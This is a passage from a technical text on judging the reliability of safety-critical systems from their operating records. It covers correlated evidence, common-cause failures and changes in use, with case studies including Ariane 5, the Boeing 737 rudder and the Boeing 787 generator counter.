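Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the next design is sound is 2/3 after one sound design, 11/12 after ten and 95% after 18. An assessor who knows more about the maker's methods can start from a more favourable prior, but how fast the record raises the probability still depends on the number of designs.

The rule assumes that the new design comes from much the same people and methods as the old ones. It also assumes that the assessor knows which earlier designs were sound, but a clean record shows soundness only for the conditions in which a design ran.

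Daniels and Tudor use an argument of this kind themselves. They report that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly, and they conclude that the standard has been sufficient for certifying aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument too, but a vague one. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of the systems met the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and that they did so because of the standard. They could then estimate the probability that the next system will meet the target. If 98 systems had all met it, the rule of succession would give a 1% chance that the next one misses it. Littlewood and Strigini expect that even a good estimate would leave too high a probability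 of catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, though testing and operation could then reduce that probability.

The count also depends on what an assessor calls a failure. Daniels and Tudor leave out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were unsafe, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Under IEC 61508, failures caused by mistakes in the requirements are also systematic failures. Counting one of the 18 designs as unsound lowers the rule's estimate of the probability that the next design is sound from 95% to 90%, which doubles the estimated chance of a fault.

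Ladkin describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for chemical plants. The sensors' software has not caused a failure in decades, but it is older than IEC 61508, so the company would nominally have to rewrite it by the standard's methods to use the sensors in a new safety application. Ladkin thinks keeping the old software would be more sensible. The rewritten version might be just as good, but the decades of operation would be evidence only about the company, not about the new software. His argument depends on the new application being similar enough to the old ones.

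### A hidden fault in an aircraft

Suppose a maker has produced 18 sound aircraft designs, and an assessor therefore gives its new aircraft a 5% chance of having a serious design fault. If the fault exists, the system fails whenever a particular combination of sensor readings occurs, which happens on average once in 10 million flights. The fleet then completes a million flights without a failure.

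Of 1,000 such designs, 50 would have the fault. Each faulty design would average 0.1 triggers in a million flights, which gives it a 90% chance of a clean record. About 45 of the 50 would therefore have clean records, as would all 950 sound designs. The chance that a design with a clean record has the fault is then 45 in 995, or about 4.5%, only slightly below the assessor's initial 5%.

| Clean flights | Chance of a clean record if the fault exists | Chance that the fault exists |
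|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 1 million | 90% | 4.5% |
| 10 million | 37% | 1.9% |
| 30 million | 5% | 0.3% |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 0.0002% |

After 100 million clean flights, the chance that the fault exists is about 1 in 420,000. The record almost rules out the fault, even though the fault is systematic and the software is fully deterministic.

If the trigger never arises in present use, a faulty design is certain to have a clean record. All 50 faulty designs stay in the count along with the 950 sound ones, so the chance of a fault remains 5% after any number of flights. A fault would do no harm until the airline started flying in conditions that trigger it, and the earlier flights would give the assessor no evidence about whether the design was faulty.

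An assessor usually does not know which of these two cases she is in. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely, so that 25 of the 50 faulty designs have a trigger that arises once in 10 million flights and 25 have one that never arises in present use. After 100 million flights of each design, the first 25 have almost certainly failed. The other 25 are among the 975 designs with clean records, so a design with a clean record still has a 2.6% chance of a fault, and more flights of the same kind will not lower it.

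## Counting how much of the evidence is independent

Suppose an airline flies one aircraft type from Oslo to Tromsø several times a day all winter. It soon has thousands of flights, but they are much alike. If the aircraft performs badly in some Arctic condition, the airline will probably see many failures, and otherwise it will see few or none. The 3/T rule treats every flight as an independent test, so it overstates the evidence. Before using the rule, an assessor has to replace the number of flights with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

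### Why copies of one design succeed and fail together

Copies of a design often receive the same inputs. Suppose the ten vessels of solvent all stand in one plant and share a cooling pump. When the pump stops, all ten overheat within the hour, and the manufacturer logs ten demands. These are ten separate observations of the seals, because each seal wears at its own pace, but effectively one observation of the stored limits, because ten identical controllers compare nearly the same temperature with the same number.

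The calendar is also an input. A million copies of the leap-year program that run through 2019 produce a million years without failure, but every copy has processed the same 365 dates, and they all fail on 29 February 2020. Similarly, aircraft in one region share the same weather, and a bad delivery of fuel to an airport can affect the engines of every aircraft that refuels there.

Failures also cluster within the operation of a single unit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons from earlier research. Inputs usually change gradually, so once they enter a region that the design handles badly, they tend to stay there for a while. A first failure may corrupt data in memory that later runs depend on. Conditions can also get steadily worse, for example when an aircraft flies deeper into a storm.

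An assessor can avoid some of this dependence by choosing a larger unit of exposure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, treat a whole reactor emergency, including every sensor reading during it, as one demand. The equivalent for aircraft is to count flights instead of seconds. A run of failures then falls inside one unit, but the assessor has far fewer units to count.

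### How runs of failures hide a high failure rate

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two parameters, the probability of failure per demand and the probability that a failure follows a failure.

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of demands. If the demands are independent, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 of them without a failure. Suppose instead that after any failure, the next demand has a 90% chance of failing too, so failures come in runs of ten on average. If the system still fails on 0.1% of demands overall, these runs start a tenth as often as isolated failures would. The chance of 3,000 clean demands rises to 74%, and an assessor needs about 30,000 clean demands instead of 3,000 to support an upper bound of 0.1%.

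In the extreme case of dependence between outcomes, a failing system keeps failing and a working system keeps working. A system with a 10% failure probability then has a 90% chance of showing no failures, however long it operates. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic, and they show how to include an assessor's doubts about independence in a Bayesian calculation.

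### The design effect

Pollsters face the same problem when they save on travel by interviewing 20 people in each of 50 villages. Neighbours tend to vote alike, so these 1,000 interviews provide less information than interviews with 1,000 people from all over the country. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss, which also applies to flights:

1. Score each flight 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and call the variance of one score σ².
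2. If the m flights in a group are independent, the variance of the group's total is mσ².
3. If any two flights in the group have a correlation of ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance. The total becomes mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.05 in the poll, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the 1,000 interviews provide as much information as about 513 independent ones.

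When failures are rare, the within-group correlation ρ is roughly the chance that a given flight fails if another flight in its group has failed. At ρ = 0, one failure doesn't change the other flights' chance of failing, and at ρ = 1, if one flight fails, the whole group does.

A small correlation can have a large effect in a large group. At ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1.19 for a group of 20 and 201 for a group of 20,000.

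### Ten million clean flights in 500 groups

Suppose an aircraft type has completed 10 million flights without a certain failure. The assessor sorts the flights by route and season into 500 groups of 20,000 and judges that ρ is 0.01. If she ignored the groups, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence would be 3 in 10 million per flight.

With a design effect of 201, the effective sample size is 10 million divided by 201, or about 50,000 flights. The upper bound is then 3/50,000, or about 6 in 100,000.

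A fuller calculation uses a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate and flights within a group fail independently at that rate. The group rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its two parameters add up to 1/ρ − 1, which is 99 here. If p is the average failure rate over all groups, the chance that a group of 20,000 flights has no failure is very nearly

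exp(−99p × ln(1 + 20,000/99)) = exp(−526p).

For 500 groups the chance is exp(−263,000p). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of p = 3/263,000, or about 1.1 in 100,000, which is 38 times the uncorrected figure. The 10 million flights provide as much evidence as about 263,000 independent ones.

### Why the two corrections differ

The two corrected bounds differ by a factor of five because they use different measures of batch size. In the beta-binomial model, a group has about a 526p probability of containing any failure and contains 20,000p failures on average, so a group with any failures has an average of 20,000/526, or about 38. A clean record is evidence about how often batches occur, regardless of their size, so the bound rises by a factor of 38.

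The design effect is calculated from a variance, which gives large batches extra weight. Suppose one batch has a single failure and another has 99. The average batch size is 50 if each batch counts equally, but about 98 if each failure counts equally, because nearly all the failures are in the large batch. When failures are rare, the design effect equals the average over failures, which is 201 in the flight example.

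If all batches were the same size, the two methods would agree. For example, if no flight fails in most groups and 1% of flights fail in the rest, then ρ is again 0.01, every bad group has about 200 failures, and both methods give an upper bound of 6 in 100,000. The beta distribution instead assumes that many bad groups are only mildly bad. Unless the assessor has reason to believe that, the design-effect figure is safer.

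The choice of ρ matters even more than the choice of method. The table gives upper bounds per million flights for the same 10 million clean flights.

| ρ | Beta-binomial model | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 86 | 600 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

In the last row, each group counts as one observation, and the bound is 3/500.

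In the model, further clean flights lower the bound more if they come from new groups. If ρ stays at 0.01 and the airlines fly another 10 million clean flights on the same routes in the same seasons, the beta-binomial bound falls only from 11.4 to 10.1 per million. If they fly them in 500 new groups instead, it falls to 5.7.

### Where a value for ρ can come from

An assessor cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because she would need to see whether failures bunch together and there are none. A fleet with ρ = 0 and one with ρ = 0.1 can produce the same log of 10 million successful flights, so she has to justify a value of ρ on other grounds.

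One way to estimate ρ is from minor failures in the same fleet. Suppose the aircraft logged 300 harmless navigation faults, and the average fault shared its group with 40 others. Dividing 40 by the 20,000 flights in a group gives a ρ of about 0.002, and the beta-binomial bound on the serious failure becomes 3.2 per million. The assessor still has to explain why the serious failure would cluster in the same way. Faults in a navigation database may cluster by route, for example, while a fault that only icing can trigger would cluster by weather.

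She can also consider what would trigger a failure. If it needs a rare combination of sensor readings, engineers may know whether that combination would recur on most winter flights of a route or only on one flight in 10,000. Records of older aircraft types that did have serious failures can help too. She is unlikely to be able to estimate ρ to within a factor of two from any of these sources, so it makes sense to report the bound for several values of ρ, as in the table.

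### Counting the meltdowns at Fukushima

The same difficulty arises when a record does contain failures. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down within days. An analyst who wants a failure rate per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) has to decide whether to count one event or three.

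Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts Fukushima as one event. It lists 10 events with reactor core damage in more than 19,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2021, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as three events raises the total to 12, or about one per 1,600.

The choice makes more difference when there are fewer events. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who counts well-known severe accidents at five commercial reactors in close to 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 3,000. But three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, and counting those as one accident gives three accidents, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years.

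Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate at which a given reactor melts down includes all five meltdowns, because three separate reactors melted at Fukushima, while the rate at which an accident happens somewhere includes only three events. The uncertainty is the same for both because it depends on the number of independent events.

An analyst who enters five failures into the usual formula gets a multiplier of 10.5 and an upper bound of one meltdown per 1,400 reactor-years. That bound is too low because the formula assumes the failures were independent. With three independent accidents, the multiplier is 7.8 and the bound on the accident rate is one per 1,900 reactor-years. Each accident melted 5/3 reactors on average, so the bound on the meltdown rate is about one per 1,200 reactor-years. This is still slightly too low because it ignores the uncertainty in an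 average taken from only three accidents.

Some analysts of stations with several reactors prefer to count site-years, but how to define the rates is still disputed. The choice of counting method also can't settle the larger dispute about nuclear risk. Ramana criticised reactor makers' estimates, such as Areva's figure of one core-damage incident per 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor. That rate is hundreds of times lower than the historical rate, whether Fukushima counts as one event or three, but the historical rate comes from older designs.

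### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The reactors in that record have many different designs. Adding up experience across designs is easiest to defend if separate teams make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. The answer also matters for systems in which several versions of a program vote.

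Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program read radar points for a simple anti-missile system, checked 15 conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

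Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 (including those six) were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed together.

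Programs written at different universities still shared failures. One program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and one from Virginia also failed on 94 of them.

Some of the shared faults were errors in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they can do by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the 45 faults in the experiment appeared in two or more programs.

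Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and were written by students, although the student with the most real-time programming experience also made several of the shared mistakes. Some advocates of multi-version software attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements.

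### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent work does not lead to independent failures. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

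average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so two programs fail together at least that often. They fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 10% of programmers get each hard input wrong, and nobody gets the other inputs wrong. A program then fails on 0.1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000.

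This is the same calculation as for groups of flights, with inputs in place of groups and programs in place of flights. Knight and Leveson's counts allow an estimate of ρ. If one program failed on an input, any other program had on average a 1.8% chance of failing on it too, compared with an overall failure rate of 0.07%.

Voting makes failure more likely on the hardest inputs, those that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs will be wrong 65% of the time.

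Teams that work by different methods may find different inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a later paper by Littlewood and Miller, extends the theory to that case and finds that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulties. This covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independence would predict.

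### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write programs from a specification. They combined five agent tools with 23 models from several companies and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

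The agents' programs also failed together too often. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages didn't help much. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from two conditions about circles. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that covers them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger if the points are nearly in line.

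Ron and colleagues then formed every trio of the 48 programs and let each trio vote. A single program failed 387 times on average and a trio 131 times, and 68% of trios never failed. They see this as strong evidence that voting is useful. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million, so shared mistakes removed most of the expected benefit.

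Shared mistakes can also mislead an assessor who applies the rule of succession to a maker's earlier designs. If the teams behind 18 aircraft designs all made the same error about a condition that no aircraft has yet met, all 18 will have clean records, and she will count them as sound when none is. The two experiments make this possibility harder to dismiss, but they don't show how common such shared errors are among professional teams.

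### The beta-factor model

Hardware engineers use a simpler method, the beta-factor model, for the same problem. They often install two units so that one can act if the other fails, but some causes disable both, producing what engineers call common-cause failures. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures have causes that also disable its partner at the same time, and the rest are independent.

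Suppose a plant fits two relief valves to each vessel. A worn seal puts each valve out of action for about 0.083% of the time, or 833 parts in a million. If the seals wear independently and a technician tests both valves on the same day each month, both are out of action together for about one part in a million. If instead 5% of failures have a common cause (β = 5%), perhaps because the same hot vapour attacks both seals, common causes disable both valves for 5% of 833, or about 42 parts in a million. Independent failures that happen to overlap add just under one part, for a total of about 43.

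The second valve therefore makes the protection about 20 times better than a single valve does, rather than 900 times better. A third valve would barely improve the protection if the common causes disable all three.

A fleet can measure β, unlike ρ for a clean record. A fleet of 5,000 vessels with two valves each has about 200 worn seals a year. If β is 5%, about ten of those will be in five vessels where one cause disabled both valves, and technicians will find them at the monthly tests. A vessel in the fleet would overheat with both valves disabled only about once in 90 years, so a record of only those events would contain almost no information about β.

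Many products have too few failures for that. An annex in the IEC's 2025 draft of Part 6 of IEC 61508 has tables for scoring sensors, final elements such as valves, and logic units, and a method for deriving β from the scores. The draft adds methods for duplicate channels on one circuit board and for complex chips. The annex covers only hardware-related common-cause failures.

The calculation therefore doesn't cover the wrong temperature limit. Both valves on a vessel store the same wrong limit, so the pair fails on 0.1% of demands, just as a single valve does. That is more than 20 times as often as worn seals would disable both valves. A second valve from another maker would help only if that maker's engineers had not copied the limit from the same table.

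## Checking whether past use covers future conditions

Even if every demand in an operating record was independent, the record is evidence only for the mix of demands it contains. Several well-documented failures happened because nobody compared that mix with the one the system would face next, or because nobody had identified the condition that mattered.

### Identical or merely similar

Ladkin and Littlewood use a maintenance mode to explain why past and future patterns of use must be identical. Some critical software has such a mode so that technicians can look at its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and while it is on, the software rarely produces the output its safety function needs. The developer knows the combination, but a client who wants to reuse the software may not. The developer's operating records will usually leave out maintenance sessions,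 because these sessions don't seem part of normal operation.

If the client's new plant matches the record except that its sensors occasionally produce this combination, the software will occasionally fail there. This happens even though the two patterns of use differ in only one input.

If replacing a share δ of the old demands would turn the old mix into the new one, the failure probability in the new use is at most δ higher than in the old. For example, if one future demand in 1,000 is of a kind that the record does not contain, and the others arrive in the same proportions as before, the failure probability rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the system fails on every demand of the new kind.

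For a record of 300 failure-free demands, the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.1%, which hardly matters. For a record of 30,000, the same increase takes the bound from 0.01% to 0.11%, and a claim that just reached SIL 4 drops to SIL 2. A similar pattern of use is enough for a modest claim, but for the strictest claims future use must be almost "identical" to past use, as Ladkin and Littlewood put it.

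The calculation also assumes that a strange input causes only one demand to fail. Software that stays in maintenance mode until someone resets it will fail on the following demands too. Ladkin and Littlewood add that a malicious insider who knows the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually.

### An input that nobody had listed

An assessor can compare two patterns of use only for the inputs she knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a team of assessors who examined software for a moderately critical application. The developer assured them that it did not depend on GPS signals. The software had no function that needed a location and called no outside software known to use GPS, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

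Hours of operation with a GPS signal are no evidence about operation without one. Comparing the developer's list of inputs with the client's would not have revealed the problem, because GPS was on neither list. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore ask for very high assurance that no unnoticed feature of the environment affects the software. A good way to get some of that assurance is to remove something that has always been present and watch what happens, as the assessors did with the jammer.

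### Half a million hours in milder plants

*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example in which the operating record is misleading even though the new conditions are within the product's specification. A company has 100 temperature sensors in industrial plants. In a year, they run for more than half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure, which is enough for SIL 1 at 95% confidence. The surrounding air is normally about 100 °C. When something goes wrong, it can reach 500 °C and contain caustic substances for a few hours, after which the operators shut down the plant, inspect the sensor and start up again.

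A new customer's plant reaches these extreme conditions for a few hours every day. The company sells it sensors with the same software but newer supporting chips, because the chip maker has discontinued the old ones. The new chips report errors more often in harsh air. The software can handle these reports, but it has never received four at once. The third time that happens without a restart, the error log overflows its memory and the software stops. In the old plants, a shutdown and restart had always cleared the log before it filled up.

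The sensor now fails about once every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in about 11 years. The clean record had supported an upper bound of 6 failures per million hours, but the actual rate is about 3,000 per million. The new chips contributed to the failures, but Ladkin focuses on the assessor, who judged the two uses "sufficiently similar" because both were within the specification. A specification lists the conditions a product should withstand, but an assessor also needs to know how often and for how long each occurs.

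### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement.

Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it. The Board presumed the engineers thought "it was not wise to make changes in software which worked well".

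The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The designers had found seven variables for which such a conversion might fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or large safety margins would keep those three low enough. This was true on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large about 37 seconds after main engine ignition began.

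The software treated the error as a sign that the computer had broken, and shut the computer down. That would have been sensible for a random hardware failure, because a backup unit was running in parallel. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned too sharply and broke up.

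No Ariane 4 flight could trigger the fault, so no number of successful flights would have been evidence about it. The same was true of the aircraft with a hidden fault in the earlier calculation.

Engineers could have fed the unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned trajectory on the ground, and the Board concluded that this would have revealed the failure. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested against it. Simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the actual units, partly because the project considered the units already fully qualified. The Board saw a definite risk in relying on previous use on Ariane 4 in this way.

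### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took more than four years to establish the cause. In *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999), the NTSB concluded that the rudder most likely swung as far as it could in the direction opposite to the pilots' command.

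A valve with two sliding parts, one inside the other, directs hydraulic fluid to the rudder. If the outer slide jams away from its neutral position and the inner slide then moves too far, fluid flows the wrong way and the rudder moves against the pedals. A jam affects one valve on one aircraft, much like other random hardware failures. The design fault was that a single jam could reverse the rudder, and pushing harder on the pedal would only make things worse. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that the same mechanism had most likely caused the crash of United flight 585 in 1991 and an incident on Eastwind flight 517.

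By the time of the 1999 report, 737s had flown more than 92 million hours since December 1967. Three events is about one per 30 million hours, so it is not surprising that the fault went undetected for decades. The two crashes alone are a rate of about 22 per billion hours, compared with the present target of one per billion for a single catastrophic failure condition.

The fleet's overall accident record did not reveal the rudder problem. Between 1988 and 1997, airlines lost 43 Boeing 737s, or 0.99 per million departures. The rate was 0.95 for the Airbus A320 family and 1.19 for the 727. Without the two rudder crashes, the 737's rate would have been about 0.94.

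The record of minor events was more informative. In 1974 a crew reported that the rudder had moved fully to the right on touchdown, and investigators found that a small metal ball had stuck the two slides together. In 1982 and 1984 the valve's manufacturer examined units from aircraft whose rudders had locked or kicked in flight, but could not determine why. Boeing knew of 187 reported events between 1990 and 1994 in which a 737 yawed or rolled unexpectedly, compared with three for the DC-9 and MD-80 series in about 75 million flight hours. The gap is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable because reporting was mostly voluntary.

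In July 1992 a United captain who was checking the rudder on the ground moved the pedals faster than usual, and one of them jammed. Tests showed that the unit from his aircraft could drive the rudder the wrong way after a rapid or full pedal movement. When investigators tapped the valve's housing, the unit worked normally again. Airline pilots seldom need full rudder in flight, so millions of hours of ordinary flying rarely exposed the valve to these conditions. The FAA required a design change from March 1994, but the change addressed a different way the slides could move too far. The USAir crash happened six months later.

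In a 1997 letter, the NTSB mentioned that nobody had reported a rudder malfunction caused by a jammed outer slide. The pilots' union claimed in its submission on the accident, published in AVweb's *USAir 427*, that some of these jams leave no marks on the metal. If so, a mechanic who inspected a valve after an odd rudder movement might find nothing wrong with it, which could explain the lack of reports.

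For a fault like this, the relevant exposure is the number of flights on which the outer slide jammed, which is unknown and may not be much larger than three. The NTSB expected the redesigned valve to prevent this kind of reversal, but it warned that other failure modes might remain in the 737's rudder system. If those also depend on a rare jam, the 92 million hours are much weaker evidence about them than the total suggests.

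### The Boeing 787 and 248 days of power

Each generator on the Boeing 787 has a control unit with a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then goes into a failsafe mode and stops supplying electricity. According to a US directive in the Federal Register (2015), the four main units would all do this at the same time if they had been switched on together. The aircraft would lose all its alternating current, possibly in flight, and the crew could lose control.

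Boeing found the fault in a laboratory. The directive does not describe the counter further, but a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second takes about 248 days to reach 2,147,483,647, a common upper limit for whole numbers in a computer.

Airlines had been flying the 787 since 2011. In January 2016, eight months after the directive, the Japanese airline ANA completed its 100,000th 787 flight. Boeing (2016) described ANA's flights as about a quarter of all 787 passenger flights, so the whole fleet had made about 400,000. These flights provide a good deal of evidence about faults that take a few hours to appear. For the counter, however, one trial is 248 days of continuous power, and a fleet whose mechanics switch off the power every month or two never completes one, however many years it flies.

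An assessor could have learned more from the longest stretch of continuous power in the maintenance logs. If that was 100 days, the fleet's record would cover the counter only up to 100 days. The same check works for any condition measured on a scale, such as horizontal velocity, temperature or time since the last restart. The assessor finds the most extreme value in the record and checks whether future use will go beyond it.

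The regulator first addressed the danger by limiting future use, and only later changed the design. From May 2015, airlines had to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which took one hour of work and kept the counter below half its limit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software for the control units. Such a restriction is often the easiest way to make a record relevant, because it keeps future use within conditions the fleet has already met.

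### Estimating the share of conditions not yet seen

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has completed a million trips. An assessor sorts them into types by road, weather, traffic and time of day. Some types have thousands of trips and others only one. She wants to know how likely the next trip is to be of a type that none of the million trips belongs to.

A formula by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next trip will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of trips. If 200 types appear exactly once in a million trips, the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

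This is because a trip removed at random from the record is of a type not found among the remaining trips only if that type appeared exactly once. There are 200 such trips, so the chance of removing one is 200 in a million, and the next trip should be about as likely to be of a new type.

The argument can also be written as an equation. If type i has probability pᵢ on each trip and the trips are independent, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n trips is

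sum over i of n·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that the n-th trip is of a type not seen in the n − 1 trips before it is the same sum without the factor n. The expected number of types seen once, divided by n, is therefore exactly that chance. With a record of a million trips, the chance that the next trip is of a new type is almost the same.

With 10 million trips a month, a fleet would then make about 2,000 trips of types not in the record. It would not necessarily fail on them. If all the trips in the record were free of failures and the pattern of use stays the same, the 3/T rule still gives an upper bound of 3 failures per million trips, including trips of new types. But all 3 failures could occur on the 200 trips per million that are of new types, so the record is compatible with a failure rate of 1.5% on those trips, which is 5,000 times the bound for trips in general.

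### How the answer depends on the sorting

The estimate's weakness is that it depends on what the assessor counts as a type. The table gives invented figures for one record of a million trips, sorted into types in four ways.

| How the assessor sorts the trips | Types seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next trip is new |
|---|---|---|
| Road type and weather | 0 | 0 |
| Also traffic and time of day | 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
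| Also the exact route | 400,000 | 40% |
| Also the position of every nearby car | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The case of Ladkin and Littlewood's client, which had 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, is close to the last row, because almost every run was different.

Sorting trips by type works if the system behaves in much the same way on all trips of one type, but an assessor needs to understand the design to know whether it does. Someone who had sorted Ariane 4 launches by weather and payload would have found nothing to worry about, because those categories leave out horizontal velocity. Sorting a log also can't separate the hours with a GPS signal from those without one if nobody recorded whether there was a signal.

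The estimate also assumes that future trips follow the same pattern of use as past ones. If the taxi company is about to open in a snowy city, the assessor can't tell from the record of its present cities how many trips will be of a new type. She needs a sample of trips from the new city, for example from human-driven cars with the same sensors, so that she can count how many have no counterpart in the record. If she samples 3,000 trips and all of them have a counterpart, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of the new use that the record does not cover.

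### Use in software testing

Software testers use the same formula to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The tester sorts the inputs by the path each one takes through the program's code. If a million inputs have caused no crash and 200 paths have appeared exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking a new path. If crashes happen only on paths not yet seen, the next input is no more likely than that to cause one.

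The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has proposed using this figure as a ceiling on the residual risk, the chance that continued testing would expose a failure. The ceiling is higher than the 3 in a million that the 3/T rule would give for the same clean run, but that rule needs a constant mix of inputs. Many fuzzing tools change the mix as they go, producing more inputs like those that recently reached new code. This change also biases the path estimate, so testers have to correct for it. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the inputs the tool generates, not those from the program's users.

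### Rescaling a bound to a new pattern of use

If an assessor knows how common each type of demand was in the record and will be in the new use, she can convert the old upper bound into a new one. Let vᵢ be the share of old demands that were of type i, wᵢ the share of new demands that will be of that type, and pᵢ the chance of failure on a demand of that type.

1. The failure probability in the old use is the sum of vᵢpᵢ. After n clean demands, the 95% bound on this sum is 3/n.
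2. The failure probability in the new use is the sum of wᵢpᵢ.
3. Let r be the largest of the ratios wᵢ/vᵢ. Each wᵢpᵢ is then at most r times vᵢpᵢ, so the new sum is at most r times the old one.

The new upper bound is therefore 3r/n. For the relief valves, suppose the other 9,990 vessels hold either water-based liquids or oils, and 990 of them switch to the solvent after 3,000 demands without a failure.

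| Liquid | Share of demands before | Share after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-based | 55% | 50% | 0.91 |
| Oils | 44.9% | 40% | 0.89 |
| Solvent | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

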